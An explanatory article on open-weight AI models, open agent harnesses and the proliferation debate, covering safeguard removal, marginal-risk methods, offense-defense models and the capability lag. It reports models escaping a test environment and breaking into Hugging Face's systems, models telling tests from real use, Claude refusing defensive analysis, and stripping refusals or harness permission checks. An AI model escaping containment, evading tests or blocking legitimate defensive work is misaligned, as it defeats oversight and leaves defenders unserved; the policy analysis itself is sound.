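# Open-weight AI models and open agent harnesses: the proliferation argument and the comparison with nuclear weapons

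## Open-weight models, agent harnesses and the proliferation argument

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it can do depends mostly on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learns in training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are closed in this way. Developers of open-weight models put the weights on the internet, where anyone can download them and run or change the model.

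An agent harness is software that gives a model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it repeatedly until a job is finished. A model run this way is called an agent. Several of the most popular harnesses are free, have public code, and work with almost any model.

Proponents of the proliferation argument hold that strong open-weight models, combined with open agent harnesses, give everyone, including attackers, access to autonomous systems. They argue that users can remove the safeguards from these systems and that nobody can recall the copies. They conclude that developers or governments should hold back the strongest weights, and many cite the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. Opponents respond that open models benefit research, competition and defence, and that a ban in one country would only move the releases to another.

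### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model cuts text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training begins with random weights, written θ, and an error score L that measures how badly the model predicts real text. Each training step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error:

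θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. Developers at the frontier repeat this adjustment over trillions of tokens on thousands of chips and save the resulting weights as a file.

Fine-tuning repeats the same step, starting from the finished weights and using a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Because refusals are trained in this way, anyone who holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning on examples of a model complying, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with refusals. Developers have built more than 170,000 derived models on Qwen, the open family of the Chinese company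 Alibaba, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report by Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. The largest open-weight model at the end of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per weight, the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a server full of data-centre chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, takes up about 14 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The claim that "anyone can run it" is therefore true of the small models, but only people who can pay to rent the hardware can run the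 largest.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places AI models on a spectrum from closed to open-source, with open-weight models in between. An open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and information about its training data, while an open-weight model comes with only the weights. In everyday use the distinction has faded, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. The distinction matters little for the proliferation argument, because the weights are all a user needs to run or alter the model.

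### Which safeguards survive a release

Developers of closed models rely on several layers of protection, most of them outside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these layers still work once the weights are public.

| Safeguard | In a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program blocks harmful ones | The user can leave the filter switched off |
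| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | The developer sees the traffic and can cut someone off | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Patches and withdrawal | The developer changes or removes the model for everyone | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Present in the download until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Filtering of the training data | Dangerous material never enters the weights | Lasts longest, because the user must teach the model what it never learned |

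Two OpenAI releases show why it matters whether a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could stop distributing the model, but it could not withdraw the copies users had already downloaded.

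Filtering training data, the bottom row of the table, interests safety researchers most, but its record is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work in which removing whole scientific fields from the training data, such as the biology relevant to weapons, produced models that lacked knowledge of the subject and gained fairly little of it under fine-tuning. Filtering did much less for general tendencies such as toxicity or the habit of refusing, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it would work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need such similar knowledge. They also say that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both that takes.

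Closed models are not safer in every respect. Users get around the refusals of both open and closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can notice misuse and respond, and releasing the weights gives up that option.

### What a harness does, step by step

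Suppose a user has a folder of forty scanned receipts and wants a spreadsheet with the total for each month. She types that goal into a harness. The harness adds standing instructions, a description of every available tool (list a folder, read a file, write a file, run a command) and any notes from earlier sessions, then sends the whole text to the model.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the folder. It outputs a short request in a fixed format, in effect "list the files in Receipts". The harness recognises the format, checks the request against its permission rules, may ask the user to approve it, and runs the command. It adds the forty file names to the text and calls the model again, and the model outputs a request to read the first receipt. This cycle repeats, and the text grows each time. Receipt 17 comes back blank because it is a photograph. The harness adds the blank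 result to the text, and the model then outputs a request for a tool that reads images, without anyone having had to write a rule about photographs.

The model remembers nothing between calls, so the harness sends it the text it needs each time. The maximum length of that text is called the context window, which TechNode puts at around a million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. When the text gets too long, the harness replaces the oldest part with a summary. It also saves useful facts to a file, such as that one garage bills in Swiss francs, and loads them when the user returns. The loop stops when the model gives an answer with no tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

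The loop would work the same way if the goal were something other than receipts. The permission check is a few lines of code in the harness. If the code is public, a user who wants an agent that never asks for permission can delete those lines, much as the owner of an open-weight model can leave out the filter.

There is little data on how much the harness adds to the model. In *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open code repositories and cites a test of one model in eight harnesses, using the same 25 tasks and tools. The model completed 17 tasks (68%) in the worst harness and 22 (88%) in the best. A test this small is weak evidence for any general claim, but Zaninotto remarks that this comparison is about the only thing anyone has measured properly.

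### The open harnesses in use in late 2026

OpenClaw popularized the personal agent, a program that runs on the user's own machine and works through the user's own accounts. Its main successor is Hermes Agent, which the New York laboratory Nous Research launched in February 2026. It soon passed OpenClaw in daily use, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* in *The Batch*. Hermes Agent keeps notes across sessions and writes its own "skills", which are reusable procedures drawn from earlier jobs. Users can command it from Telegram or WhatsApp and run it on a five-dollar rented server, according to Amplifying's *Hermes Agent*. It comes with more than forty tools, and it can start scheduled jobs without a user present and split a job among subagents, which are further loops that the first loop starts.

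Evidence on popularity usually comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and ranks applications by the tokens they consume. Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* reports that OpenRouter's daily view on 26 May 2026 showed 629 billion tokens for Hermes Agent and 154 billion for OpenClaw. In a later ranking, Hermes Agent was still first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code and two open coding agents, Kilo Code and pi. By August, OpenClaw had fallen to ninth among coding applications, according to Amplifying.

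OpenClaw is still in active development. Its second version, released on 31 August, had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and a foundation now runs the project, according to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). The new installer looks for models already on the user's computer and connects to them automatically, so combining open weights with an open harness no longer takes much skill. Another release followed in October, according to the project's notes for *v2026.10.1* (2026). OpenClaw had roughly 389,000 stars in September on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026). Zaninotto found 246,000 for Hermes Agent that month, 208,000 for opencode, 119,000 for OpenAI's Codex, 106,000 for pi and 88,000 for OpenHands.

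Stars are bookmarks, so they are weak evidence of use. Smith points out that the OpenRouter ranking covers only traffic that passes through the service from applications that have chosen to take part. It therefore omits anyone who runs downloaded weights in a harness on a private machine, which is a more serious limitation here because the proliferation argument is about those users.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

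The debate over releasing weights predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 1,900 times as many). It published only a much smaller version at first because it was concerned that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

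In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its Llama models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted them for public download. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating, and that July the company released Llama 2 openly under its own licence.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming, and governments and stock markets reacted strongly. It also let outside safety researchers study a model near the frontier, as Casper and colleagues note. It was less useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They contrast it with the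 models of summer 2026, which they judge capable of much of the coding and agent work that had made Anthropic rich.

The first release that summer was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 51 on its general index, seven points above the next open-weight models, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (17 June 2026). GLM-5.2 was no larger than GLM-5.1 but scored 11 points higher, so anyone with the hardware for the old model could run the much better one. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, first as a service. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) was still discussing what would happen "if weights are released". Moonshot AI later released them, and by 21 August Cloutier and colleagues were discussing Kimi K3 together with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

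The strongest open release since then is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Moonshot AI had trained it further for coding and long-running agent tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on a harder version of the index in late October, before the weights were released. It scored 46, compared with 58 for the leading closed model and 32 for the best models whose weights were already downloadable. It beat every closed model in the comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's component tests.

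### The argument in six premises

People seldom state the proliferation argument in full. Spelled out, it needs six premises:

1. Open-weight models soon reach dangerous levels of capability.
2. Users can remove the models' safeguards, and nobody can undo the release.
3. Open harnesses turn the models into autonomous agents.
4. Some of the people who hold these agents will cause serious harm with them, or the agents will cause it without anyone's intending it.
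5. Defenders cannot make up for this, even with the same tools and better ones.
6. Restricting release is feasible and worth its cost.

If the first five are true, open release makes the world more dangerous, but it does not follow that anyone should restrict it. A reader who accepts all five but thinks restriction is hopeless will want to put the effort into defence instead.

Assessing the first premise requires capability tests and some view of where danger begins. The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, has averaged four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. The level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous is much harder to determine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that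 several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. With lags this short, open models have since caught up with those models on general benchmarks. But failing to rule out such help does not show that the models would provide it, and general benchmarks are a poor guide to skill with pathogens.

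The release of model weights is irreversible, as the second premise holds, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The removal of safeguards has to be studied by experiment. Casper and colleagues already count thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, so the useful experiments measure how many examples and how much computing this takes, and how much it damages the model's other abilities. Irreversibility also makes testing before release more important. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that testing can miss a dangerous ability. The developer of a closed model can correct such a mistake when it is discovered.

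Evidence of autonomy should come from controlled tests in which open-weight models, not only the best closed ones, work through long tasks inside a harness. Good answers to single questions are weak evidence of autonomy. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error finishes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time, so small differences in reliability determine what it can do unattended.

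Assessing harm requires both trials that compare people working with and without a model and records of what has happened outside the laboratory. Both should be used to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow. If an attacker could have done the same thing with a search engine or by tricking a closed model, the attack doesn't count against the release. Accidents also happen with closed models. In the best-known accident of 2026, two OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

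That incident also bears on defence. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's investigators turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after Claude refused much of the analysis. One case is limited evidence on whether a tool that both sides have generally favours the attacker or the defender. That question is partly theoretical, and the answer probably differs between fields. A software company can send out a patch overnight, for example, but there is no equivalent for a population without a vaccine.

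The last premise depends on the record of past attempts to restrict models and on what users would lose. Brookings argues against it that American rules penalising open weights would favour a few closed providers and leave the lead in open models to other countries. It adds that those who call for restrictions on Chinese models offer little or no evidence of a threat. That second claim can be challenged premise by premise, but the claim about other countries is harder to answer, because Chinese companies made all the leading open releases of 2026 described above, and an American law would not remove their files from servers abroad. The premise is stronger on timing, because a developer who withholds weights can still publish them next year, whereas one who publishes them cannot recall them. Users who wait do lose out in the meantime.

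The nuclear comparison is appealing because only nine states have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first bomb, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and treaties, export controls and inspections are part of the reason. Applied to AI, the comparison still has to be tested, and it depends on several claims that could each be wrong independently. One is that the harm from a widely held AI agent is anything like the harm from a bomb. Another is that governments could agree on limits and check that others keep them. A third is that AI has a bottleneck like fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Producing fissile material takes large, conspicuous plants, and a state that gives some away has less of it. The usual candidate for a bottleneck in AI is the advanced chip. Chips are scarce and countable, and training a frontier model takes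 thousands of them, but copying a finished model only requires downloading it.

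## Theoretical arguments about who gains from open release

Attackers and defenders download the same weights. Which of them gains more depends on two factors that theory can identify but not quantify: what each could already do without the model, and how fast defenders can repair the weaknesses attackers find.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for judging open releases that has since become common. They take one threat at a time and estimate how much marginal risk an open model adds to it. One of their two worked examples is the attacker who automates the search for flaws in software:

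1. Name the threat and the attackers. Lone hackers, small groups and state agencies could all use such a tool.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers have long had free tools for this, including fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while the defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything.
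4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with one. They also doubted that a closed developer could reliably spot this misuse, since honest security staff search for flaws too.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
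6. State the assumptions. The main one is that defenders will go on having better tools than attackers.

On this basis they judged the marginal risk low. But they wrote in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, so anyone using the method now has to repeat the fourth step for the agents of late 2026. The assumption about better tools also needs to be rechecked. Defenders can usually pay for a stronger closed model than the open ones attackers download, but that doesn't help if the model refuses the work, as Claude did with Hugging Face's investigators.

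The same steps gave a very different result for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models could run on a phone or laptop, users had fine-tuned them to depict particular victims, and there were documented cases of harm. Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable. They thought it was too late to contain the general models and recommended cracking down on the fine-tuned versions.

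They also checked seven published analyses of open-model misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They point out that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open release made anything worse. They acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Small additions that accumulate

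Marginal risk is the difference from a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether that difference looks small or large. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over the last one, but after twelve releases the attack is about three times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). Any fixed percentage increase compounds in the same way.

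The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring added risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open weights, because nobody can withdraw them. It rejects any policy of comparing each open release with the developer's previous one as "a slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks only that developers say whether their baseline is the world before modern AI or the riskiest model already available.

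Closed developers use moving baselines too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the thirteen safety frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company could therefore relax its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor has killed more passengers. Under such policies, a single open release could also weaken the safeguards on several closed models, which a study of the open model alone would miss.

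A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* puts the objection more bluntly. It imagines a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether a second, equally careless laboratory makes this acceptable. It does not, because two such laboratories bring the monthly risk to almost 2%. But this example is about accidents, whose risks add up. The risks of deliberate misuse add up less, because an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from another just like it. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect accidents, such as harmful health advice, to increase with the number of users, but add that an attacker can sometimes combine two different models to do what neither could do alone.

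There is a case for using each baseline for a different purpose. To judge whether withholding one model would prevent any harm, a developer should compare it with what people can already download, because withholding it achieves little if an equal model is available. Deciding when the whole series of releases should stop requires a fixed baseline instead.

At least one leading open developer, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, acknowledges the problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, states that small increases across successive releases can add up to a substantial one, and advises developers to review the total periodically. But it also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Since the frontier keeps rising, a model could qualify for those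 checks while being stronger than any model that existed a year earlier.

### When publication helps the defender

Supporters of openness often borrow an argument from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that argument applies to other fields.

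On the attacker's side, they consider whether he would have got the knowledge anyway and whether he can use it. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves, a middle group they call the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, this group includes everyone who can rent a server but could not pay for the training. An open harness adds people who could not have built an agent. A large intelligence agency may gain rather little. Tse and colleagues add that the groups help one another, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for people without that skill.

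On the defender's side, the main considerations are whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields:

| Published knowledge | Is there a fix? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | By automatic update |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine | Person by person |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (published in 2003) | Only replacing the master-key system | Building by building |
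| How to fake a voice on the telephone | Only partly, through detection or new habits | By changing how people deal with one another |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | No adequate one | Does not apply |

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned that AI mostly exploited human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are slow to change. That was a fair description of AI in 2020. But agents that break into computers exploit ordinary software flaws, so the same framework supports openness more in that case than their general conclusion does, and less in the case of pathogens.

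Weights also differ from the cases in the table. When a software flaw is published, defenders learn exactly what to repair. A published model instead gives both attackers and defenders a better tool for finding flaws, so the outcome depends on how hard each side searches.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled such a search. A system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker spends effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. Each side searches at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of usable flaws is

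E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of flaws an attacker can use is the number he finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides spend two units of effort, the attacker ends up with 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable flaws. With five units each he has 2.5, the maximum. With eight he is back to 1.6, and with ten he has none because the defender has found them all. In this example, equal increases in effort help the attacker up to five units each and help the defender beyond that.

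An open release may help one side more than the other, and small differences matter a great deal. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each unit of effort finds one at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws the defender misses. Before the release, the attacker has two units of effort and the defender five, which gives the attacker one usable flaw on average (2 × 5/10). If the release adds three units to each side, the attacker still has one (5 × 2/10). If the attacker gains three units but the defender gains only one, because it already had a strong closed model, the attacker has two (5 × 4/10). If the attacker gains one unit and the defender three, the attacker has 0.6 (3 × 2/10). These figures are illustrative, but they show why it matters which defenders lack good tools today. A bank that already pays for a frontier model gains less from open weights than a volunteer who maintains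 a free program.

The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but real companies keep adding code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both run the same downloaded AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender.

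Attack can still succeed at high levels of effort. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example, a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, an attack with ten missiles scores one hit on average, and an attack with a hundred scores ten. Defence would catch up only if the ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. The reversal in the software model requires a defender who can cover every weak point and reliably defend each one. A company can at least try to do that with its own code. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and it is doubtful that either condition holds for a population without a vaccine.

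### The lag as preparation time

In the search model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but in reality somebody has to write the patch and install it on every machine. The capability lag gives defenders time to do this, provided they can use the stronger closed model before attackers get an open one that matches it. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, made the related point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the best closed models give warning of what open ones will be able to do months or years later.

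Suppose that a new closed model reveals a large set of flaws, that patching starts the same day, and that the number of unpatched systems halves every h months. After a lag of L months the share still exposed is

exposed share = (1/2)^(L/h)

The table gives this share for fast patching and for a much slower kind of defence. All the figures are illustrative.

| Lag | Exposed if the number halves every 2 months | Exposed if it halves every 24 months |
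|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 84% |
| 4 months | 25% | 89% |
| 3 months | 35% | 92% |

When patching is fast, a lag of four months, about the recent average, exposes twice as many systems as a lag of six. The lag hardly matters when defence is slow, because almost everyone is exposed either way. For example, if vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build, a few months' notice of a dangerous biological capability helps very little.

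The calculation overstates how well defenders do, for two reasons. Some systems never get a patch, and work on the others starts only after the people responsible for them get access to the closed model. If starting takes a month, a four-month lag leaves 35% exposed under fast patching, the same as a three-month lag with a prompt start.

An open developer can lengthen the preparation time by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, first letting vetted security partners test the model, then opening wider access through its own service, and finally publishing the weights.

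A much more optimistic argument relies on the same lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has suggested that by the time open models become really dangerous, governments and companies will have far stronger closed systems that can detect a terrorist's project and shut it down, though he is not confident of this. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, which quotes him, replies that such protection would require surveillance of AI users worldwide, which no country could set up alone or in the time available. The post, published in February 2026, assumed a lag of six to twelve months, so the shorter average measured since then strengthens its case. Kokotajlo's argument depends on frontier progress becoming so fast that even four months is a huge lead.

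### Ten developers, one release

Every developer with a strong model decides separately whether to release it, and a single release is enough to make the capability public. The arguments above instead treat the release date as a single choice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses decisions of this kind and uses the hydrogen bomb as an example. By the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

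In the model, N people each estimate the value of an action to everyone. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each independently release with probability 0.1, the probability of at least one release is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone, even though no developer in the model is selfish or reckless. The more developers there are, the further off the most optimistic estimate is likely to be.

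By the same formula, one developer acting alone has little effect. If one of the ten rules out a release, the probability of at least one release falls only from 65% to 61%. If all ten halve their individual probabilities to 0.05, it falls to 40%. A developer that says someone else will release anyway is therefore roughly correct about its own decision, but if all ten reason this way, the probability stays at 65%. For that reason, Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this excuse from their framework and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

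Real developers differ from those in the theoretical model in ways that can make release more or less likely. They watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all ten always made the same choice, the probability would stay at 10%. But one release can also lead other developers to follow. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a case in which DeepSeek and Alibaba followed another developer's open release within weeks, with models of similar capability and no comparable safety evaluations. Real developers also have commercial reasons to release or withhold an AI model, while those in the theoretical model care only about the common good.

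Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, taking a vote, or requiring a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, two decision-makers should each go ahead only if they estimate a benefit larger than about half the typical error in their estimates. With four decision-makers, the estimated benefit should exceed the full typical error. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year had agreed on safety rules. National laws are a weaker remedy because the country that views the action most favourably will still permit it.

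The argument also applies to vetoes. If a release would be beneficial and any one of ten parties can veto it, a 10% chance of error by each gives a 65% chance that someone wrongly blocks it. A treaty that required every country's consent for each release would have this defect. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice, since dissenters acting alone brought about much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up that admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but neither side has counted them. For open weights, the curse applies only where a release is harmful on balance, and the formula cannot determine whether it is.

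### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. After Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, American and foreign companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

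The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them on release. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in models they can inspect. They also consider concentration itself dangerous, because a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot examine.

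Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also doubted that broad access favours defenders. He feared that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case.

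Both sides had money at stake. The signatories include chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Amazon and CoreWeave, and Hugging Face. A free model still needs chips and servers, so these companies profit when more people run one. Meta and Mistral publish open models, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and the makers of Hermes Agent and OpenClaw need models to put in their harnesses. Google and OpenAI, which earn money from closed models, abstained at first and signed later. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of defending its business in the name of safety. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. The chip and distillation measures he does support would also slow Chinese competitors.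 These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason to check both sides' arguments.

The signatories are right that defenders need good models, but a closed developer could give verified defenders special access without releasing the weights to everyone. Their argument is stronger where that access fails, as it did for Hugging Face, or never reaches small organisations. In the search model, a release helps the defence if defenders were poorly equipped before it, and harms the defence if they were already well equipped.

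Amodei barely addressed the signatories' argument about concentration, which is perhaps their best. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it if the provider fails, raises its prices or withdraws the model. Open weights reduce dependence on a particular model less reliably than dependence on a company, because many applications may run on the same few open models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one of those models would spread to everything built on it, and that each downstream developer would then have to install the correction.

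The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers repair it and users install the update. When a researcher finds that a model will help with an attack, its developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Inspecting released models still helps researchers learn how to build safer ones.

Amodei's case also has gaps. He disputes the claims that openness "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to develop and "necessarily" helps defenders more. The signatories stated flatly that open models broaden defensive capability and let a wide community develop safeguards, but they did not say that defenders gain more than attackers. On that point, he answers a stronger claim than theirs. His argument against banning business use is sound, but it does not address the separate proposal that developers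 should withhold dangerous weights.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. Such tests can measure whether a model is able to help design a pathogen, but not how long a vaccine takes to develop and distribute, and his argument about biology rests on that delay. He also does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Since developers cannot enforce filters and access limits after releasing the weights, acting on a failed test would often mean forbidding their release. Mandatory testing would then ban some open models case by case. Amodei accepts that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to it for biological weapons because China would be in danger too.

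## Tests of how far open models trail closed ones

To estimate a capability lag, testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If the earliest closed model to do as well is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, the lag is 131 days, or a little over four months.

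A small difference in score can change the estimated lag a lot. Epoch AI scored the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on its general index of model capability, between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, so it lagged by about five months. If it had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so an average lag over several models is more reliable than the lag for any one.

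Some testers first combine many tests into one ability score. In the simplest version of this method, each model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and

odds of success = 10^((a − d)/400)

A model that scores 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks at some difficulty, the stronger one solves ten out of eleven. This scale lets testers compare models that took partly different tests and find when closed models passed an open model's score.

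### The British study of July 2026

The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

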